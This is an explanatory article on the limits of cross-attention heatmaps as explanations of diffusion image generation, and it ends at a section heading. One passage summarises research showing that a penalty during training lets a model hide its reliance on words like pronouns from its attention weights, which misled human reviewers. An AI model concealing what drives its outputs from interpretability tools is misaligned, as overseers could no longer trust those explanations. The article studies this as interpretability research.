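# Limits of cross-attention maps as explanations of image generation

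## How a text-to-image model uses its prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written prompt. It starts with random noise and removes it over a series of steps, each guided by the prompt. In many of these models, the prompt guides the picture through cross-attention layers. For each location in the unfinished picture, these layers compute a weight for every word in the prompt. Researchers plot one word's weights across the whole picture as a heatmap, and these heatmaps are now a common way to explain which word produced which part of an image.

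*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used type of cross-attention map, called Diffusion Attentive Attribution Maps (DAAM). The method sums a word's cross-attention weights from across the network into one heatmap, which the paper presents as a measure of which parts of the image the word influences most. The paper's opening illustration shows a picture that the open model Stable Diffusion 2.0 made from the prompt "monkey with hat walking", beside heatmaps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking". If the heatmap for "hat" is bright over the hat, that is evidence of some connection between the word and that area, but it does not obviously prove that the word put the hat there. To judge whether it does, a reader has to know what the weights are and what else happens between the prompt and the picture.

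### From prompt to picture

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a language model such as CLIP, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector per token. The encoder mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so a token's vector describes more than its own word. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects the cross-attention weights in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*. They generated images from prompts of the form "a [colour] car", in ten colours, and trained a small classifier to guess the colour from the weights of a different word. Averaged over layers, its accuracy using the weights for "car" was 80% for orange and 54% for white, but only 16% for yellow. Using the weights for "a", it was 28% for white, 19% for red, and close to zero for green, orange and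 yellow. CLIP's encoder lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, which would explain why the weights for "a" carry so little information about the colour. The results for "car" show that a heatmap labelled with one word can hold information about another.

The model generates the picture as a latent image, a grid of numbers much smaller than the final image. At each denoising step, the denoising network takes the noisy latent image and the token vectors and predicts the noise. A sampler removes some of that noise, and the cleaner grid goes back into the network for the next step. Tang and colleagues used 30 steps for their images; 50 is also common. After the last step, a separate decoder turns the grid into pixels.

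A random seed sets the initial noise for each image. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, note that two seeds give drastically different images for the same prompt. Even when they kept the seed and changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, the new images had a completely different structure from the original. Because the image depends on the seed and the whole prompt together, changing one word in the prompt will often change parts of the image far from the object that the word names.

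Most samplers also use classifier-free guidance. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Tang and colleagues set the guidance scale *s* to 7.5. A heatmap for "hat" can only come from the run whose prompt contains "hat", so it describes the computation behind only one of the two predictions the sampler combined.

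### One cross-attention layer

An attention layer usually contains several heads, which are parallel computations with their own learned projections. Take one head, in one layer, at one denoising step. The network holds a feature vector $h_i$ for each image position *i*, and the text encoder has supplied a vector $e_j$ for each token *j*. Learned matrices turn these into queries, keys and values:

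$$q_i = W_Q h_i \qquad k_j = W_K e_j \qquad v_j = W_V e_j$$

The queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the text. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ measures how well position *i* matches token *j*. The layer divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, so that longer vectors do not inflate the scores. Then it applies a softmax, which makes all the scores at a position positive and scales them to a total of 1:

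$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head's output is $AV$. At position *i* that is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Finally the layer joins the outputs of its *H* heads end to end, multiplies them by an output projection $W_O$, and adds the result to the features that were already there:

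$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_O\,[\,o_i^{(1)}; \ldots; o_i^{(H)}\,]$$

Hertz and colleagues set out the attention equations for Google's Imagen model, and Liu and colleagues give the same ones for Stable Diffusion.

A heatmap shows only the attention weights $A_{ij}$. A token's contribution at a position also depends on its value vector and the output projection, and how much that contribution matters depends on the size of the vector $h_i$ it is added to.

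Besides the words of the prompt, the tokens in these equations include a start-of-text token and padding tokens that bring the prompt to a fixed length. In Stable Diffusion 1, the one-word prompt "white" becomes a start token, the word, and 75 end-of-text tokens. The softmax distributes attention weight across all of these tokens, so the added ones reduce the share left for the words.

The direction of that competition is easy to get wrong when looking at a heatmap. Here are two image positions from an imaginary "monkey with hat walking", with invented weights:

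| Image position | start | monkey | with | hat | walking | end and padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the hat | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| In the background | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Each row holds one image position's weights over the tokens and sums to 1. A cross-attention map is a column, which holds the weights that one token receives from every image position. The "hat" column is ten times higher on the hat than in the background, so the map is bright there, even though "hat" gets only a fifth of the weight at those positions. Columns have no fixed total, and drawing a map on its own scale hides how large its weights are. Tang and colleagues scale each heatmap separately in some of their illustrations, and they note that the one for a comma is weak in absolute terms. The map for "hat" also depends on the rest of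 the prompt, because any weight that another token gains at a position must come from other tokens in the same row.

### How many maps one word has

Every head in every cross-attention layer produces its own matrix *A* at every denoising step, so a word has a separate map for each combination of head, layer and step. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, count 128 cross-attention heads across all the layers of Stable Diffusion 1. They used 50 steps, which gives 6,400 maps per token per image. The larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has 1,300 heads, which would give 65,000 maps at the same number of steps. (The monkey picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0, so the figure of 128 does not apply to it.) The maps also differ in resolution, because the network shrinks the latent grid and then enlarges it again, and its deepest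 layers give the coarsest maps.

These maps differ from one another. Park and colleagues scored each head for its relevance to concepts such as "material" or "animals", then disabled heads one after another by multiplying their weights for the prompt's words by −2. When they started with the heads most relevant to material, an object lost its copper look after 11 heads, but it kept that look until they had disabled 71 when they started with the least relevant. A word's effect can therefore depend on a small share of its maps. Which heads go with which concept seems to depend less on the step, since the pattern stayed much the same over all 50 steps. Steps do matter for composition, which settles early. Hertz and colleagues saw the structure of the image already fixed in the maps from the first steps.

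Stable Diffusion also has self-attention layers, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so image positions exchange information. Whatever the word "hat" adds at one position can spread to others in the next self-attention layer, and cross-attention maps don't show that spread. Self-attention has a substantial effect on the image. When Liu and colleagues generated an image for a new prompt but replaced its self-attention weights at every layer with those from the original image, the result kept so much of the original's structure that the edit failed.

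### Separate and joint attention

Everything so far describes the U-Net, the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL. It has separate layers for cross-attention and self-attention, and information passes only from text to image. The encoder computes the token vectors $e_j$ once, and they stay the same in every layer and at every step.

In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued that feeding in a fixed text representation like this is "not ideal". They replaced the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It then puts the image and text tokens into one sequence and lets every token attend to every other, which is called joint attention. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps separate learned weights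 for text and image. FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter open model, also uses joint attention in all its blocks. Its first 19 blocks keep separate weights for text and image, while the remaining 38 share one set of projections between them (*FreeFlux*, 2025).

Not all transformers work this way. The PixArt-alpha models are transformers with ordinary cross-attention, and Imagen, a U-Net, has some hybrid layers that append the text to the keys and values of self-attention. What a heatmap contains therefore depends on the model's attention type, which can't be inferred from the backbone's name. The table follows the comparison in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

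| Model | Denoising network | Text encoders | Attention between image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | U-Net | CLIP | separate cross-attention |
| SDXL | U-Net | two CLIP models | separate cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | transformer | two CLIP models, T5 | joint |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | transformer | two CLIP models, T5 | joint, plus image-only self-attention in the first 13 blocks |
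| FLUX.1-dev | transformer | CLIP, T5 | joint |

In joint attention there is no cross-attention layer to take a map from, but there is a part of the matrix that does the same job. For a 1024 × 1024 image, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, so *A* has 4,429 rows and as many columns. Shin and colleagues split it into four blocks, according to which side supplies the queries and which the keys. Writing *I* for image and *T* for text, with the query side first, the outputs are:

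$$o_I = A_{II}V_I + A_{IT}V_T, \qquad o_T = A_{TI}V_I + A_{TT}V_T$$

Only $A_{IT}$, which has image queries and text keys, carries text values directly into the image features. It is the counterpart of the U-Net's cross-attention, and each of its columns is likewise a cross-attention map. There are again many maps. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 24 blocks and, by Esser and colleagues' rule that the number of heads equals the number of blocks, 24 heads in each, which gives 576 maps per token at every step.

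Shin and colleagues call $A_{IT}$ "T2I", while *Seg4Diff* (2025) calls the same block "I2T". In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) define the raw cross-attention map of a joint-attention model from prompt queries and image keys, which is the opposite block, $A_{TI}$. That block governs what a text token takes up from the image, and it affects the picture only through later layers. Shin and colleagues compared both blocks in FLUX.1-dev with object masks from a segmentation model, using 100 prompts, and $A_{IT}$ matched the masks better in most layers. They attribute this to the softmax, which in $A_{TI}$ divides each text token's weight among the image positions, while in $A_{IT}$ many positions can give the same token a high weight at once.

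Even the right block differs somewhat from a U-Net map, partly because an image position's weights on the text tokens sum to 1 in a U-Net, whereas in joint attention the position can put most of its weight on other image positions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, measured this in Qwen-Image, an open joint-attention model, on 553 short prompts. On average, the words of the prompt received under 5% of the image positions' attention. Another 19% went to five formatting tokens that the text encoder's chat template adds after the prompt, and the remaining three quarters or so stayed within the image. The split varies with the model, so a weight of 0.05 can be small in one architecture and considerable in another. *Seg4Diff* found that image positions in Stable Diffusion 3 give the text a disproportionately large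 share.

The other difference, which is harder to correct for, is that in joint attention the text tokens change from layer to layer, partly in response to the image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that the text vectors carry information about the current state of the picture. Li and colleagues traced this in the formatting tokens, which hold almost nothing about the prompt when they leave the encoder but pick up the object's identity from the image in the second block. By the middle of such a network, the column labelled "hat" belongs to a vector that began as the word "hat" but now also contains information from the image it is supposed to explain.

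Joint attention now looks like the usual choice for new open models. Li and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that leading systems increasingly use it, and that the newest also replace the CLIP and T5 text encoders with a large language model or vision-language model. Qwen-Image, for example, uses Qwen2.5-VL. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also treats the multimodal transformer as the modern standard and the U-Net as its predecessor. Neither source surveys every release, and much of the published work on heatmaps, including DAAM, still concerns U-Nets. Outsiders cannot draw these maps for models whose weights are private.

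## Deciding what a heatmap is claimed to show

Suppose the heatmap for "hat" in the prompt "monkey with hat walking" is bright over the monkey's hat. People who present it as an explanation may mean only that the hat is in the bright area (a location claim). They may instead mean that the word "hat" changed the pixels there (an influence claim), or that the change passed through the attention weights in the heatmap (a mechanism claim).

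| Claim | What it means for "hat" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The hat is in the bright area | A comparison of the heatmap with the outline of the hat in the finished picture |
| Influence | The word changed the pixels in the bright area | A second picture from a prompt without "hat", made with the same seed and settings |
| Mechanism | The change reached those pixels through these weights | A run with the same prompt and seed but with these weights altered inside the network |

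The tests for influence and mechanism are interventions. They change the prompt or something inside the network and keep everything else the same, including the random seed. Comparing a heatmap with the finished picture is not an intervention, so on its own it supports only the location claim.

The same heatmap can be accurate for one claim but not for another. If removing "hat" also changed the trees behind the monkey, the word influenced an area that its heatmap leaves dark. CLIP's encoder also mixes earlier words into later ones, so some information about the hat may reach the picture through the weights for "walking". The heatmap for "hat" would then show only part of how the word influenced the pixels.

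Papers don't always distinguish between these claims. Tang and colleagues set out to learn how an input word influences parts of a generated image, and they describe a black-and-white version of the DAAM heatmap as showing that "either a pixel is influenced or not". Both are claims about influence, but to support them they compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of objects, which tests location, and asked people to rate how well each heatmap fitted its word.

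### Faithfulness and plausibility

Language researchers had already asked what such ratings can prove. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that human ratings measure plausibility, because people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation.

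They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

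Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests of faithfulness that rely on correct answers supplied by people, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. An object outline is slightly different because it follows whatever the model drew. But using the outline to test a word's influence assumes that the word should affect only the object it names, which is a human expectation about the model.

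Some researchers treat a heatmap as a claim that certain parts of the input mattered more than others, and test it by erasing the parts ranked highest. They expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it simplifies the model, so they ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A heatmap could then be faithful enough for concrete nouns in one model and misleading for adjectives in another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

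### The debate over attention in language models

Most of the evidence on whether attention weights are faithful comes from text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts, answer questions, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

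They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the leave-one-out score, which is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The table gives the average agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table shows a range, it covers the two classes in a dataset.

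| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Acute or chronic anemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer, and it scores higher than the BiLSTM. This suggests that the BiLSTM does badly because its vector for one word can contain information from every other word, so a high weight on that vector doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

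Jain and Wallace then asked whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the search found a set that highlighted "was" and gave effectively the same prediction. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where a few words seem to determine the prediction and moving attention away from them did change it. They conclude that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, though they concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth either.

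In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased attention weights from trained classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted the star rating of a review. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Erasing the top item usually had a larger effect than erasing a random one. But in models that attend to whole sentences, neither erasure changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, probably partly because several sentences in a text can support the same answer.

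They then erased items one at a time until the decision changed. Erasing in order of attention weight took fewer erasures than erasing in random order, but erasing in order of gradient often took fewer still. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as those on which the attention order was faster. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace's results show the same pattern, and together the two papers are good evidence that mixing before the attention layer is a large part of the problem.

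Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument from altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand creates a combination that training didn't produce. Choosing new weights separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom, because a film review in the dataset averages 179 tokens and the model only has to combine them into one number. They argued that to show the weights are arbitrary, a critic needs a trained model that produces different weights but the same predictions across a whole dataset. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

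So they trained such models, rewarding them for matching the original predictions with different weights. It worked, but less dramatically than the search had. On film reviews the new model scored 0.906 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.902 for the original. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that saw every word without its context. On the diabetes task this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently held information about which words mattered, and the alternative weights had lost much of it. (On the anemia task the two sets did equally well.)

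Their simplest test gave every word the same attention weight and trained the rest of the model as usual. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset with the lowest correlations in the table. If a model hardly depends on its attention weights, changing them will unsurprisingly have little effect on its predictions, and that result isn't evidence against attention in models that do depend on them.

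Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can hide what a model uses. They added a penalty to the training objective for attention on a chosen set of words:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

Here α holds the attention weights, *m* marks the chosen words with a 1 and all others with a 0, and λ sets the penalty's strength. One task was to identify the gender of a biography's subject, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. For BERT, a transformer language model, the penalty cut average attention to the pronouns from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy stayed at 99.9%. BERT could reach only 72.8% on texts without pronouns, so it was clearly still using them.

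Attention weights can mislead people about what a model uses. Pruthi and colleagues trained BiLSTMs to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data that encouraged the models to rely on gender. They then showed three graduate students the biographies with words highlighted according to their attention weights. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, but 0% when they saw manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the originals. A simpler model in the study compensated for the low weights by enlarging the vectors of the words that received them, which is one reason to look at the size of a token's vector as well as its weight.

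Translation gave a different result. When the penalty cut attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1%, translation quality fell from 24.4 to 20.6 BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference translation. The model seems to have relied more on its attention weights here than in the other tasks. This experiment is also the closest to image generation, because a translation model also uses attention to connect two sequences.

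*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys only the papers that responded to the first exchange. Several of them confirm that attention weights are weakly linked to importance, but the answer also depends on the task. According to work the survey describes, when the input is a single text, attention acts more like a gate than a choice between words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that weights do agree with importance measures and human judgement on tasks with two sequences. Cross-attention in an image model has two sequences, but so did Jain and Wallace's question-answering task, where τ was only 0.20, so having two sequences is weak support for the maps on its own.

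Recent papers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to explain which laws a model applies to a case, and checks the explanations by removing the highest-weighted sentences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most strongly inclined to use the word, its attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.012 when it avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal and warns against reading them as a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

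Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, measured how much faithful information attention weights contain in models that answer questions about pictures. They blocked regions of a picture, recorded how much less likely the model's text became, and scored several methods on how well they predicted those effects. For Qwen3-VL, attention averaged over all heads and layers scored 0.40, not far above the 0.31 for random guesses. A formula that used the same attention weights, but with a learned contribution for each head, scored 0.72, so the plain average lost much of the information. DAAM also counts every head equally, so it may have the same weakness, although the scores themselves don't transfer because these models produce text.

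### What carries over to image generation

The case for attention is stronger in one respect for a U-Net than for a text classifier. Words enter a U-Net mainly through cross-attention. If every image position gave equal weight to every token, cross-attention would add the same vector everywhere and could not help place the hat on the monkey's head. The U-Net's weights are therefore unlikely to be as dispensable as the text classifier's weights on 20 Newsgroups. This is a reason to take the weights seriously as a group, but it doesn't establish that the heatmap for any one word is accurate.

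The mixing of information between words that made attention hard to interpret in text classifiers also happens in CLIP's text encoder. There, information passes only from earlier words to later ones, so heatmaps for words late in a long prompt should be trusted less than heatmaps for words near the start.

Most of the language experiments also compare words rather than image positions. A text classifier makes one prediction, and its attention weights compare the words in the input, like one row of the attention table for the monkey prompt. A heatmap is a column, which compares image positions for a single word. Evidence that attention ranks words badly therefore doesn't show that it ranks positions badly. Within one head, at one step, a word's value vector is the same at every position, so enlarging it could distort a comparison between words but not one between positions. This no longer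 holds when many heads are added together. The survey by Bibal and colleagues found few studies of attention with several heads.

Influence is also harder to test in image generation than in classification. Researchers can delete a word from a classifier's input and measure how much the output probability changes. An image has no single score like this, so someone who deletes "hat" from the prompt must decide which differences between the two pictures count and how to measure them. Serrano and Smith expected this difficulty for any task with a large range of outputs, where almost any change might alter the result. Tang and colleagues considered gradients and changes to the prompt before they settled on attention. Gradients would have required a separate backward pass for every pixel at all the steps, and in pilot experiments even minor changes to the input produced significantly different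 images. These practical reasons for using attention don't make it more faithful. Researchers have since run interventions on diffusion models.

Unlike a single-pass classifier, a model that denoises repeatedly computes its cross-attention queries from an unfinished picture that earlier steps have shaped. Once a hat has begun to form, the features in that area may match the word "hat" strongly, whether that word, another word or the initial noise started it. A high weight at a late step could therefore be a result of the hat being there, in which case the heatmap would show the hat's location correctly but be misleading about its cause.

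Altering the weights directly would test this, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to image models. Setting the "hat" weights to zero may put a U-Net in a state that never occurred during training. If this ruins the image, the cause could be the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the word. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for this reason. A careful experiment on a diffusion model would also change another word's weights by an equal amount and compare the damage.

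Finally, plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness, because anyone can see whether a heatmap for "hat" covers the hat in the picture. If a program ignored Stable Diffusion, found hats in finished pictures and painted a bright patch over each one, viewers would probably find its heatmaps excellent, but they would contain no information about how the model made the picture. In Tang and colleagues' own comparison, CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that also has no access to Stable Diffusion's internal workings, matched the hand-drawn outlines better than DAAM did.

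Their human ratings are open to the same doubt. For 2,800 word-prompt pairs, crowdworkers saw the picture with its heatmap and rated how well the highlighting reflected the word. Average ratings for adjectives, verbs and nouns were close to "good". They chose ratings because many words have no clear outline. For example, "running" might cover only the runners' knees and feet, or their swinging arms as well. But a rater who sees a heatmap over the legs can easily accept it, and might have accepted one that included the arms. They conclude from these ratings that DAAM produces "plausible maps", which is accurate in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of "plausible".

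## Averaging over heads, layers and steps

A word has thousands of cross-attention maps for a single picture, so anyone who wants one heatmap has to combine them. DAAM adds them up. For the word "hat", the method that Tang and colleagues describe works like this:

1. While the model generates the picture, record the weights that "hat" receives from every image position, in every head and cross-attention layer, at every denoising step.
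2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture by bicubic interpolation, which estimates each new pixel from the 16 nearest values in the small map.
3. Add the enlarged maps together, pixel by pixel.
4. For a black-and-white version, mark the pixels whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total in the same heatmap.

In symbols, with $\tilde A^{(t,l,h)}$ for the enlarged map from step *t*, layer *l* and head *h*:

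$$D[x,y] = \sum_{t,l,h} \tilde A^{(t,l,h)}[x,y], \qquad M[x,y] = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D[x,y] \ge \tau \max D\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Some papers say that DAAM averages the maps, because dividing their sum, *D*, by the number of maps gives an average that looks the same when plotted.

Tang and colleagues justify enlarging the maps by noting that the U-Net and the decoder are convolutional, so each position in a small map corresponds to a square around the same place in the final picture. Some of Stable Diffusion's maps are 16 × 16, which means each value covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 512 × 512 picture. Interpolation smooths the borders between the squares but adds no detail, so the outline in a heatmap can look more precise than the weights behind it.

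Recent methods still combine maps in much the same way. *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) enlarges the maps and averages them across layers, and *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) averages the maps from all heads at one resolution.

### A threshold that always marks something

The black-and-white version of a heatmap marks part of the picture for every word, whether or not the word had any effect. Softmax weights are always above zero, so the brightest pixel in each heatmap has a positive value and always passes a threshold set at a fraction of that value.

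Suppose that "hat" had no effect on the picture and that its average weight varied between 0.0001 and 0.001. With τ at 0.4, DAAM would mark every pixel above 0.0004. It would mark the same pixels for a word whose weights were 100 times larger everywhere. If the weights varied only between 0.0008 and 0.001, DAAM would mark the whole picture.

A fixed threshold avoids this. Hu, Zhang and Kuang (2025), in *D-Fusion*, use cross-attention maps to locate objects while training a model to follow prompts more closely. They mark positions whose weight exceeds a set value between 0.005 and 0.03, so a map can have no marked positions. They observed that when a prompt asks for a cat and the picture has none, the map for "cat" has no clearly bright area. A threshold relative to the maximum would hide this.

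The right value depends on the prompt. Hu and colleagues used 0.03 for "a white and marble bus" but 0.005 for "a black and woolen bus". They chose these values by checking that the marked area outlined the object in a few sample pictures, so a good fit afterwards is not independent evidence. For a published heatmap, it is simpler to print the highest average weight beside it, so that readers can see when a bright area represents a weight near zero.

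### Whether the sum needs every layer and step

In an appendix, Tang and colleagues tested whether DAAM needs all the layers and steps. They rebuilt the heatmaps from only the first *n* denoising steps, then from only the last *n*, and did the same with layers ordered by resolution. Each time, they measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The results suggest that all steps and layers contribute positively.

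That is a reason to include every layer and step when locating an object. It doesn't show that they deserve equal weight, because the test only removed layers and steps from one end or the other and didn't vary their weights. It also didn't remove any heads. Since overlap with the outlines measures location, a step could improve it without much influence on the picture.

Hu and colleagues use only the 16 × 16 maps from the first U-Net layer that enlarges the latent grid again, which they say give the best information about shape. They need a separate mask for each step, so their choice and DAAM's aren't direct alternatives.

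### What an average can hide

In an invented example, one of the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1 gives "hat" a high weight in region A of the picture and almost none in region B. The other 127 heads give it very little weight anywhere, but slightly more in B than in A.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| The selective head | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Each of the other 127 heads | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average of all 128 | 0.0146 | 0.0198 |

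The average for A is (0.60 + 127 × 0.01) / 128, or about 0.0146, and for B it is (127 × 0.02) / 128, or about 0.0198. Region B therefore looks brighter, although the only head that distinguishes sharply between the two regions gives more weight to A. Even the maximum weight of 1.00 in that head would raise the average for A to only 0.0177. Three heads like the selective one in the table would be needed to make A brighter than B. With τ at 0.4, the black-and-white version would mark both regions and would not show that the heads differed.

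The average isn't necessarily wrong here, because the selective head may have little effect on the picture. That effect depends on the size of the head's output as well as on its attention weights, so the heatmap can't show how large it is.

Individual heads can strongly affect specific parts of an image. In *Patch Explorer*, Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built an interface for changing the output of individual cross-attention heads during generation. They found two heads in layer 9 that controlled a unicorn's horn. Scaling the output of both to zero removed the horn, and increasing it made the horn more prominent. The same two heads affected the horns of other animals. A head in layer 8 seemed to be responsible for the wing of a Pegasus, which became an ordinary horse when the researchers reduced that head's influence. These examples were found by exploration and involve head outputs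 rather than attention weights alone, but they cast doubt on giving every head equal weight in a heatmap.

### Scoring heads for concepts

Park and colleagues developed a systematic way to find the heads that matter for a concept. They settled on 34 visual concepts with the help of GPT-4o, a language model, which also supplied ten words for each. The words for "animals", for example, include "dog", "cat" and "elephant". They then generated 2,100 pictures from a wide range of prompts with Stable Diffusion 1 and, for every head at every step, did the following:

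1. Pick one word at random for each concept and encode each word separately.
2. Calculate the head's attention weights from the unfinished picture to these words, in place of the words in the prompt.
3. Average each word's weights over all image positions.
4. Give the head one vote for the concept with the highest average.

At 50 steps per picture, each head receives 105,000 votes. A concept's head relevance vector lists the votes for that concept in each of the 128 heads, rescaled to add up to 128. The average value is 1, so a head with a value of 3 for "animals" received three times the average number of votes for that concept.

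Park and colleagues count votes instead of adding up weights because the scale of the scores varies widely between heads. Before the softmax, the average size of the scores was 4.11 in one head and 0.51 in another. The softmax magnifies such differences. Two words with scores of +0.5 and −0.5 get weights in a ratio of 2.7 to 1, whereas scores of +4 and −4 give a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Heads with large scores therefore tend to produce maps with stronger contrast than heads with small scores. DAAM doesn't correct for this, so the heads with large scores probably have more influence on where the heatmap is bright.

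The votes measure how well a head's image features match certain words, not whether the head affects the picture. To test for an effect, Park and colleagues ran the weakening test from the copper example on several concepts, starting with either the most or the least relevant heads. They used CLIP to score how well each picture still matched the concept. If the ranking is right, the score should fall sooner when the most relevant heads are weakened first, leaving a gap between the two curves.

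The area of this gap averaged 10.12 over six concepts, compared with 0.62 for three random orderings of the heads. The ranking is clearly informative, though the strength of the evidence varies by concept. For material, the gap was 6.63, and one random ordering reached 5.85. The method also worked in SDXL. A sofa disappeared after Park and colleagues weakened the 211 heads most relevant to furniture, but when they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had weakened 711. The method failed for facial expressions, where the order made no meaningful difference.

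This test multiplies a head's weights by −2, which goes further than switching the head off. The head then subtracts twice what it normally adds for each word, and a softmax can't produce negative weights. The random orderings put the network in an equally unnatural state, so general damage can't explain the gap between the curves. But the test doesn't measure how much a picture depends on a head's normal contribution.

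Park and colleagues also used the vectors to correct misinterpreted prompts. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the plant when "lavender" means the colour, for example, so they rescaled the word's map in each head by twice the head's relevance to colour minus its relevance to plants. Across ten ambiguous prompts with ten seeds each, such corrections reduced the share of pictures that people judged to be misinterpretations from 63.0% to 15.9%. Different heads can evidently affect different meanings of the same word, which a heatmap that adds all the heads together can't show.

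### Selecting heads for a heatmap

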